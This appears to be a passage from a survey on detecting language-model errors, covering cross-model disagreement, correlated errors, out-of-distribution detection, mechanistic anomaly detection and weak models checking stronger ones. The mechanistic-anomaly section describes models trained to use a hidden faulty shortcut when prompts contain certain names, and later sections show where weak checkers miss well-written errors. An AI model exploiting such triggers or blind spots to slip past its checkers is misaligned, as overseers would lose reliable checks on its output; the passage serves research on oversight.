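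An error can also become stable partway through a long answer. Suppose a model invents a university for a scientist and then describes the scientist's time there. The later details are false too, but they follow from text that the model has already written. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured this in four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was about 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first ones, so the check was weaker for most of the false claims.

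### Bringing in a second model

A second model may not have learned the same mistake. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. They used this to build a better detector:

1. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer.
2. Software records the second model's internal state, the list of numbers it has computed by the end of the answer.
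3. A small program called a probe turns these numbers into a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong.
4. The detector takes a weighted average of this score and one from a probe on the first model's internal state.

The researchers trained the probes on answers already marked right or wrong, so the detector draws on the competence of whoever supplied the correct answers, as well as on what the second model learned from its training text. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, using the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

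The second model can add information that the first lacks even when it is less capable, though the gains from small models are modest. On self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B alone did slightly worse, at 0.813, but combining the two gave 0.845. Combining Qwen2.5-7B with a 3-billion-parameter model from its own family gave only 0.836, while combining it with Llama 3.1 70B gave 0.879.

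Many commercial models don't give users access to their internal states. Using only text, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers differ in meaning from those of other models, in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. If a question has only one right answer and two models disagree, at least one is wrong, even if each gives the same answer every time.

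Their main experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared drawing two answers from each model with drawing ten from a single model, so both methods used ten answers. Adding the other models improved the average AUROC on every set of questions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both are older models, and the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is still weak.

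Disagreement between models also causes false alarms. A helper model that doesn't know the answer will often disagree with a model that answered correctly, and two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the method worked best when there was one right answer and the models usually agreed on it. Even so, a helper less than half the size of the first model improved error detection.

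The second model can also read the first model's answer without writing its own, which takes less compute. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable each token in the first model's answer is according to the second model. In its example, the first model confidently gives the wrong year, 1942, and the second assigns that year a low probability. This method requires access to the second model's probabilities, but no answers already marked right or wrong.

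### How often different models make the same mistake

All these methods fail if the second model makes the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often that happens, using answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33%. In another collection, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

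These figures don't contradict the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues counted all the questions on which the first model made a self-consistent error, including those the second got right. If the second model answers 80% of those questions correctly and repeats the first model's error on 60% of the rest, it shares only 12% of the first model's errors. Multiple-choice questions also make shared errors more likely, because they limit the number of possible mistakes and give every model the same plausible wrong option.

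The share of the first model's errors that the second repeats is more useful for a checker. It depends on how often the second model is wrong on the same questions and how often the wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure. It draws five answers from each model, pairs them up, and takes the pairs with at least one wrong answer. It then calculates the share of those pairs in which both answers are wrong in the same way.

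Models from the same company tend to make more similar mistakes, so a checker should prefer a second model from a different company. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also chose the same wrong options more often, even when they came from different companies. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found the opposite for programming, where the stronger of twelve models had less correlated failures. This may be because a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

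Recent evidence from other subjects suggests that consulting many models may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because the models shared errors and partly because it gave weak models as much influence as strong ones. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

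*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while between human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because when something happens that everyone had good reason to think unlikely, all the forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 models, including GPT-5.5, attempted 330 open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. With so few problems the estimate is rough, but it suggests that tests on pairs of models can make a large group look more reliable than it is. A majority vote could not have been right on any of those 17 problems,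 but comparing answers could still show that something was wrong if the models gave different wrong answers.

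## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Suppose a hospital has a program that sorts chest X-rays into "healthy", "pneumonia" and "fluid on the lungs", and someone gives it a photograph of a cat by mistake. The program still picks one of the three, because it has no other options. Running it again wouldn't expose the error, since it normally gives the same answer every time. But a checker who has never studied medicine can see that the picture isn't an X-ray.

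The cat is an out-of-distribution input, or foreign input for short, because it comes from a different source than the program's training data. A detector needs a record of familiar inputs, or a program trained on them, but it doesn't need any information about lungs. Most detectors give each input a score.

### Three scores for unfamiliarity

The simplest score comes from the classifier's own output. For each class *k*, the classifier computes a number *z*(*k*), and then turns these numbers into probabilities:

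*p*(*k*) = exp *z*(*k*) / Σ exp *z*(*j*), where the sum runs over all classes *j*.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed flagging an input when its highest class probability is low. But inputs unlike the training data can still get high probabilities, because the exponential function used to compute them magnifies small differences between scores. If a chest X-ray classifier scores a picture of a cat 4 for pneumonia, 1 for fluid and 0 for healthy, pneumonia gets a probability of 94%. If the pneumonia score were 2, it would get 67%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its highest class probability averaged 91%. Their detector still distinguished the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the digits usually got even higher probabilities.

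A second score measures distance. A neural network processes an image in layers, and the last layer before the answer produces a list of numbers called features. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form:

*d*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*f* − *μ*(*c*))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*(*c*)).

Here *f* is the list of features for input *x*, *μ*(*c*) is the average list for training examples of class *c*, and Σ is now a matrix that records how much the features vary, separately and together. For example, if two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an input that is 2 above the class average on only the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1. An input that is 2 above on only the second has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, because the second feature varies less.

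The third score uses a separate model that estimates the density *p*(*x*), which describes how concentrated the training data are around *x*. The detector flags inputs with low log *p*(*x*). This score needs no class labels and, of the three, sounds closest to a direct measure of familiarity.

### Foreign images with a higher density

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that density can point the wrong way. They trained density models on one set of small images and measured the density of another. The table gives the results in bits per number in the image, where fewer bits mean a higher density:

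| Training images | Images tested | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | New photographs of the same kinds | 3.46 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.39 |
| Clothing | New pictures of clothing | 2.96 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

Density models trained on photographs gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to photographs, so a detector that flagged low densities would have rejected the familiar photographs first. Three types of density model had this fault, and averaging five models didn't remove it. The fault didn't occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers gave photographs a lower density.

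House numbers get a higher density because they have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less. For example, under a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, data drawn with mean 0 and variance *v* have an average log density of −0.92 − *v*/2. The average is −1.42 for data that match the curve (*v* = 1), but it rises to −1.04 for foreign data with *v* = 0.25, because these data cluster near the peak.

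Nalisnick and colleagues could raise the density of any set of images by making them greyer, which moves the pixels towards the middle of their range. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits, though hardly any photographs look like that. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images generally get high densities. Correcting the score for complexity produced detectors about as good as the best of the time, or better.

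### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Users of a classifier mostly want to know whether its answer is wrong, and how closely the input resembles the training data is only a clue. The classifier may misread a blurred X-ray from the machine that produced its training images, yet correctly read a clear one from a new machine.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how well detecting unfamiliar inputs could catch a classifier's errors at best. They knew the source of every test image, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They ran 54 tests with three kinds of unfamiliar image: images of things the classifier had no class for, distorted versions of familiar images, and images with tiny changes designed to cause errors.

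In most of the tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share in the tests with distorted or altered images, and it also rejected many correct answers there. It rejected no correct answers in the tests with new classes, because the classifier could not answer correctly on an image from a new class.

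One of the distortions was extra brightness. A classifier in the study was right on 93.7% of ordinary images and 55.2% of brightened ones. For 10,000 of each, that gives:

| Images | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (all accepted) | 9,370 | 630 |
| Brightened (all rejected) | 5,520 | 4,480 |

The perfect novelty detector catches 4,480 of the 5,110 wrong answers, a detection rate of 88%, but it also rejects 5,520 of the 14,890 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 37%. It isn't clear how bright a picture has to be before it counts as unlike the training data, since the classifier was still right 80% of the time at a milder setting.

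The share of errors caught also depends on how common foreign inputs are. If this classifier received 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 from new classes, the perfect detector would miss the 630 errors on ordinary images, or 6% of all 10,630 errors. With only 100 images from new classes, those 630 would be 86% of 730 errors. A hospital that rarely receives foreign images would therefore catch few of its program's mistakes by looking for them.

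Hendrycks and Gimpel had tested highest class probability on both questions from the start. These are some of their AUROCs:

| Classifier's task | Finding wrong answers on familiar inputs | Finding foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.97 | 0.85 (printed characters) |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 0.93 | 0.95 (photographs of scenes) |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 0.82 | 0.95 (product reviews) |
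| Parts of speech in news articles | 0.96 | 0.61 (blog posts) |

The score was better at distinguishing product reviews from film reviews than at detecting the program's mistakes on film reviews, although a program that can judge film reviews may also judge many product reviews correctly. The score had difficulty distinguishing blog posts from news, but it was very good at detecting errors in that case.

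Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and found that the ranking depended on the criterion they used. They recommend judging detectors by the errors they catch. They also suggest excluding training examples that the classifier gets wrong from the record of familiar inputs. For one simple detector, this raised the average detection rate from 75% to 77% with little effect on the share of alarms that were real.

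### Features that a classifier does not need

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores are unsuited even to finding inputs from outside the training distribution. Class probability measures uncertainty about which label to give, and distance measures whether the features are unusual. Both can miss an input from outside the distribution if it has a clear label and ordinary features.

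In one experiment, a classifier trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The classifier hadn't learned any feature that separates cats from dogs, because it didn't need one to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'.

To find out how much of the problem a better score could solve, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of familiar and foreign images. Ordinary detectors aren't trained on foreign images, so the classifier's result is a rough upper limit on theirs. On a difficult set of foreign images, it stayed below 0.95 even for a very large model trained on images from across the internet. The practical detectors did worse, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Using only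 the most useful combinations of features improved the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best combinations for one foreign set made the score worse on others.

Uncertainty about an image's label is an unreliable sign that the image is unlike the training data. Familiar photographs that show several objects have uncertain labels because more than one label fits, and several scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Many unfamiliar images also get a confident label. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

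Better density estimates don't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that *x* is foreign are

[*p*(*x* if foreign) / *p*(*x* if familiar)] × (the odds that any input is foreign).

A density model estimates how common an input is among familiar data, but detection also depends on how common it is among foreign data. Suppose familiar numbers follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign ones follow a bell curve around 2. A model centred on 0 describes the familiar numbers correctly, but it gives −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is much more likely to be foreign. Li and colleagues show that moving the model's centre far to the left improves detection, even though the model then describes the data very poorly.

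The training data doesn't show what foreign inputs look like, so an obvious remedy is to add examples of them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It labelled bottles and cans as something else, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Another remedy is to train the classifier to be uncertain about a large collection of foreign images, but this can make it worse at its main job. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found that some leading methods of this kind lost about 15% in accuracy when images contained slight noise. They proved that when the model struggles to tell noisy images from foreign ones, training it to be uncertain about the foreign ones raises the minimum error on the noisy ones. Their own method separates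 two sources of uncertainty, and in their tests it detected foreign images without this loss.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds to Li and colleagues with results that mostly support them. Across 19 tests on documents, text and images, a simple program given labelled examples of familiar and foreign inputs separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors given only familiar inputs did not match it. For discussions of Mac hardware, they scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the program scored 0.88.

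But Balachandran also shows that a badly built test can make a detector look much worse than it is. One detector got an AUROC of 0.326 at flagging office memos as unfamiliar. Accepting the memos was correct, because they were among the model's training documents and in the detector's record of familiar inputs. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the same detector scored 0.911, and plain distance scored 0.937.

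Scores like these suggest that the detectors are often useful, although, as Li and colleagues argue, they aren't guaranteed to work on the next kind of unfamiliar input. The objection about uncertainty also matters less when the goal is to catch wrong answers. A photograph of several objects resembles the training data, but a classifier that gives several labels similar probabilities is more likely to be wrong about it.

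### When familiar examples are enough

In learning theory, a detector that learns only from familiar examples succeeds if its error rate approaches the best possible rate as the number of examples grows. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method achieves this for all kinds of data. One obstacle is that the same input can sometimes come from either the familiar or the foreign source. The best decision then depends on how common that input is among foreign inputs, which the detector has never seen. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different detectors.

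Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out which assumptions are enough:

| What the designer knows | Can familiar examples suffice? | Can the designer say in advance how many? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a known size separates them | Yes | If the familiar inputs lie within a region of known width |
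| They don't overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | If the familiar inputs lie within a region of known width |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar region has no dents or holes | No, with two or more features | No |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density, so they don't pile up on the region's edge | Yes | No, with two or more features |

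A detector can fail even when foreign and familiar inputs don't overlap, because a foreign input can still lie arbitrarily close to a familiar one. However many examples the detector has, they don't show whether the space between them contains foreign inputs. If the detector accepts that space, it may accept foreign inputs, and if it rejects the space, it may reject most new familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if 10% of inputs are foreign, no method can guarantee an error rate below 9% in every case without overlap, which is barely better than the 10% error rate from accepting everything.

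A known minimum distance between familiar and foreign inputs solves this problem. Suppose every foreign input is more than 2 units from every familiar one. A detector that accepts inputs within 2 units of a training example and flags the rest will never accept a foreign input, and its false alarms will become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region.

The detector can't measure the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone, so somebody has to learn its size from another source. The gap must also exist in the features that the detector uses. Dogs and cats differ in many ways, but there was no gap between them in the features that Li and colleagues' classifier had learned.

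### Language models and their training text

A hospital can keep a list of the X-rays it used to train a classifier, but people outside a language-model company usually can't list the text used to train its model. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, point out that this text is often secret, and too large to process even when it is available. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that the text is also so varied that it blurs the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Few requests are clearly unlike everything on the web, in the way that a picture of a cat is clearly unlike an X-ray.

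Developers can avoid this problem by defining "familiar" as the model's current job instead of its whole training text. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a recipe sent to a model trained to summarise news articles. Its detector uses information about individual tokens and improved on earlier methods for summaries and translations. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), further training on text from the job can also help a language model recognise inputs from outside the job. An alarm shows that the request is outside the job, but the model might still summarise the recipe well.

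Liu and colleagues adapted two detectors from image classification to look for wrong answers directly. They treat each token as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible class. At each step the model has an internal state *z*, and it scores token *c* as *w*(*c*)·*z* + *b*(*c*), where *w*(*c*) and *b*(*c*) are fixed in training. If *a* is the highest-scoring token, the internal state would have to move by about

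|(*w*(*a*) − *w*(*c*))·*z* + *b*(*a*) − *b*(*c*)| / ‖*w*(*a*) − *w*(*c*)‖

before *c* overtook it. One detector averages this distance over the alternatives and over the whole answer, after adjusting for how far *z* lies from the average internal state in training. A small result means that slight changes would have led to different words.

That average is unknown because the training text is unavailable. Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point where all tokens' scores are as nearly equal as possible, which they could calculate from the model. In a trial with their other detector, this substitute worked better than an average measured on sample questions.

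The two new detectors had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 on common-sense and mathematics questions for two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers, had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.70 on the same questions, but it used three answers per question instead of the usual ten. The new detectors need only one answer and add almost no computing time. Their advantage can disappear when answers are only a few tokens long.

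### Unusual activity inside a model

An input that looks ordinary can still make a model work in an unusual way. For example, the model might respond to a detail in the wording that its supervisors haven't noticed. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch this by recording a model's internal activity on trusted examples and flagging later inputs that produce different activity. It doesn't require anyone to know what the activity means.

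Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained another group, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with four Alice-type names. They then had to recognise the Bob-type prompts among harder questions with new names of both types. These are the average AUROCs across the detectors:

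| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors were perfect on addition and multiplication, but no detector worked well for every task and model. The test's design may have caused some of the failures. In the population task, the correct answers were all "true" in one set of ordinary examples and all "false" in the final test, so even normal prompts could have looked unusual.

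Combining detectors is unlikely to help much if they measure nearly the same thing. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the results of two methods that read the model's internal activity. Detectors based on how each part of the model affected its answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but a simple combination of the two types didn't improve the results.

Switching off parts of the model doesn't seem to reveal much more. The detector that Balachandran tested on memos does this in 25 different ways and records how the model's internal state changes. Across the 19 tests, it did not meaningfully improve on measuring plain distance.

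An unusual case also isn't necessarily wrong. The faulty shortcuts in Johnston and colleagues' experiment sometimes gave the right answer. For Mistral, the distance detector had an average AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the shortcut agreed with the correct answer and 0.79 where it didn't. It therefore detected the shortcut about equally well in both cases, so someone using it to catch wrong answers would have received many false alarms.

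## Weak language models checking the answers of stronger ones

A language model can try to judge directly whether another model's answer is right, which detectors of unusual inputs don't do. It reads the question and the answer, reasons about them in writing and gives a verdict. It can try this even when it would probably fail to solve the problem itself. How well this can work depends on whether checking an answer is easier than producing one, and researchers disagree about that.

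### Whether checking is easier than producing

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, as Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). A Sudoku puzzle can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but almost anyone can quickly find out whether it works.

Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* applies the idea to work that is too long for one person to check. People miss many of the bugs in a large program, but if a language model flags a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than find it alone. Some evidence for this comes from a 2022 experiment, described in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they also read a model's criticisms.

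However, a person can confirm a bug by looking at one place in the code, but would have to look at all of it to confirm that there are no bugs. If the second model overlooks a bug, the person has nothing to confirm. Similarly, a visitor to a website can see that photographs load, but can't see whether strangers are able to read private messages.

Checking an answer can be impossible even when producing one is easy. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. A checker can get around this by rejecting any program it can't follow and asking for a simpler one. This works if the task has a simple solution, though the checker will also reject some correct programs.

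Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that checking the answer to a factual question takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. For example, someone who doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't tell whether 1648 is the right year.

Both sides can be right, because their examples come from different kinds of task. Experiments can measure the advantage for language models on a particular task.

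### Fifteen models as solvers and checkers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models as both solvers and checkers. Fourteen were open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. All are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The problems came from three areas:

- 2,347 mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiads
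- 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines
- 901 multiple-choice questions that test reasoning, including logic puzzles and graduate-level science

Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the average success rate across all the models served as the measure of the problem's difficulty. Every model then judged eight answers per problem from each solver, half of them wrong where possible, without being told the correct answer.

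The checkers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on the share of wrong answers they caught. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject a correct answer when their own solution is wrong.

In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks one of the two matching balls among the six in his bag, so the probability is 1/3. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o, checking its answer, calculated 1/5 and rejected it. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its check contained a solving mistake like this.

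A checker that works this way can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and, if the solver's errors are split evenly between the two wrong options, accepts half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct answers accepted, is 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues think this is why some checkers scored below 50% on hard reasoning questions.

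Stronger solvers' errors were harder to detect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B, which has fewer parameters than the checker but is better at mathematics. The comparison used only problems on which every solver had made at least one error, so the stronger solver's errors didn't simply come from harder problems.

Weak solvers more often made errors that were easy to spot, such as contradicting themselves, getting simple arithmetic wrong or never giving a final answer. One problem asks for the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama 3.1 8B correctly wrote that the sum is odd if exactly one of the numbers is 2. It then counted those cases as even and concluded that the sum is always even. A checker can reject this solution without finding the correct answer,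 13/18. Strong solvers tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Overall, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers. But the relationship depended on the difficulty of the problems:

| Average success rate on the problems | How checking improved with the checker's own solving ability |
|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | Hardly at all, except in mathematics, where balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% |
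| 40% to 50% | Steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80% to 90% | Steadily at first, then steeply among models that solved over 90% of the problems |

On mathematics problems with a success rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as checkers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even the better model didn't understand these problems well enough to check them reliably. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 percentage points. Evidently, a model that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's solution.

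Two models trained to reason at length before answering showed mostly the same patterns. Errors by stronger solvers were also harder for them to detect, but unlike the other checkers, they detected more errors on easier problems.

### Where a better checker makes little difference

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much a checker improves a set of answers. They removed the answers it rejected and measured what share of the rest were right. With GPT-4o as the checker, Gemma 2 27B's lead over the smaller Gemma 2 9B fell from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5 on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems.

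GPT-4o and a much weaker checker, Qwen2.5-7B, gave similar improvements on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on answers by strong solvers. This is only modestly encouraging for weak checkers, because neither checker improved the answers by more than about 10 percentage points in these cases.

On easy problems, both checkers recognise correct answers and there are few errors to remove. On hard problems, GPT-4o's extra ability doesn't make it much more accurate than the other checker. When the solver is strong, both checkers miss most of its errors.

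Filtering out the answers a checker rejects improves accuracy only slightly when the solver is already strong. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers. If a weak solver is right 60% of the time and the checker detects 68% of its errors, 82% of the accepted answers will be right. If a strong solver is right 90% of the time and the checker detects 17% of its errors, filtering raises the share of right answers only to 91%. A checker that detected 30% of the strong solver's errors would raise it to 92%.

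### Choosing a checker from a different family

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks. They compared the gain when a model checks its own answers, those of a larger or smaller model from the same family, and those of a model from a different family. They measured the gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. This difference is also the most a solver can gain by trying again until the checker accepts.

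Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger models were better at checking answers from other families, but they didn't gain more from checking their own.

The strongest models in the study already checked their work while solving, so a second check by the same model may find few remaining errors. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

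Similarity between the two models may also have contributed to Qwen2.5-72B's low detection rate on Qwen3-32B's errors, since the same company developed both. But similarity can't fully explain the low rate, because nearly all the checkers Zhou and colleagues tested detected fewer errors by stronger solvers.

The gains also varied by task, and were larger for mathematics problems, Sudoku and satisfiability than for general knowledge, science and social science questions. Lu and colleagues explain that a proposed solution to a Sudoku or satisfiability problem is quick to check, while checking a factual answer requires the relevant knowledge.

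The gains were also small for matrix multiplication. Freivalds's randomised method can check a product of large matrices with less work than recomputing it, although Lu and colleagues write that checking a matrix product offers no shortcut. The small gains therefore don't show that matrix products are inherently hard to check. The method helps only if the checker uses it, and it saves no work on very small matrices.

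### Checking olympiad proofs step by step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about checking. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

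Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checkers may not need to be as powerful as the best solvers.

This comparison is biased towards checking, though. If a model has written 58% of its steps correctly, a checker that calls every step correct will judge 58% of them correctly. Checking then scores higher than writing if the checker catches even a few more errors than it raises false alarms. The comparison also provides little evidence about weak checkers, because each model checked its own steps.

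The main experiment is more relevant, because it had 29 models check all the solutions. Pandit and colleagues report two different averages of the detection rate and the share of correct steps accepted, from which we can recover both rates:

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |
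| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% |

The weakest checkers accepted nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard mathematics problems, and suggest that a checker may need a minimum level of that ability. But a checker doesn't have to be large, since gpt-oss-20B, the second model in the table, has 20 billion parameters and caught more than half of the errors in steps written by some of the strongest models of 2025.

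That result depended on giving gpt-oss-20B time to reason. A combined score for the two rates was 60 out of 100 when it reasoned only briefly, compared with 71 at the highest reasoning setting. Taking a majority vote of up to 16 verdicts, each reached after brief reasoning, hardly improved the score.

### Plausibility or partial competence

A checker can catch an error through a plausibility check, by noticing something in the text that looks wrong, such as a contradiction. If it has some competence at the task, it can also work out enough of the solution to see that the answer is wrong.

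Weak models use some competence when they check answers. They often attempt the problem themselves, and models that solve more problems are usually better checkers. But competence can't easily explain why Qwen2.5-72B's detection rate fell from 68% to 17% on the same problems, because its ability to solve them didn't depend on who had written the answers. If it had always solved the problem correctly and compared the final answers, it would have caught well-written mistakes as often as clumsy ones.

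If competence alone would give the checker a 17% detection rate, then it caught about three quarters of the errors it found in the weaker solver's answers because of how they looked. This is a rough estimate from one checker and two solvers. The checker may also reach the same wrong answer as the strong solver, which would lower the detection rate for a reason unrelated to how the errors look.

Weak checkers can miss errors in well-written proofs. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held for every value but proved it for only one. This is like concluding that *x*² = 2*x* for every *x* because it holds when *x* = 2. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. The equation was well formed and nothing in the step contradicted it, so a checker had to check whether the argument covered every case.

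A better test would record whether the checker found the actual mistake. When only the verdict is recorded, a model that rejects a faulty proof for the wrong reason is marked correct, although it may accept the next faulty proof. *FindTheFlaws* points out that most experiments have recorded only the verdict. It provides solutions with errors marked by experts, so that researchers can compare a checker's reasons with the marked errors. The solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban.

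### People checking answers in unfamiliar subjects

People who don't know a subject face the same difficulty, even when they can look things up. An influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that they could overcome it by talking to a language model. People who used the model answered more questions correctly than the model alone or people without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation. People may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 70% of the questions they know and 70% of those they don't. The person would then get 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79 answers right, compared with the model's 70, without catching any of the model's 21 errors on the unfamiliar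 questions.

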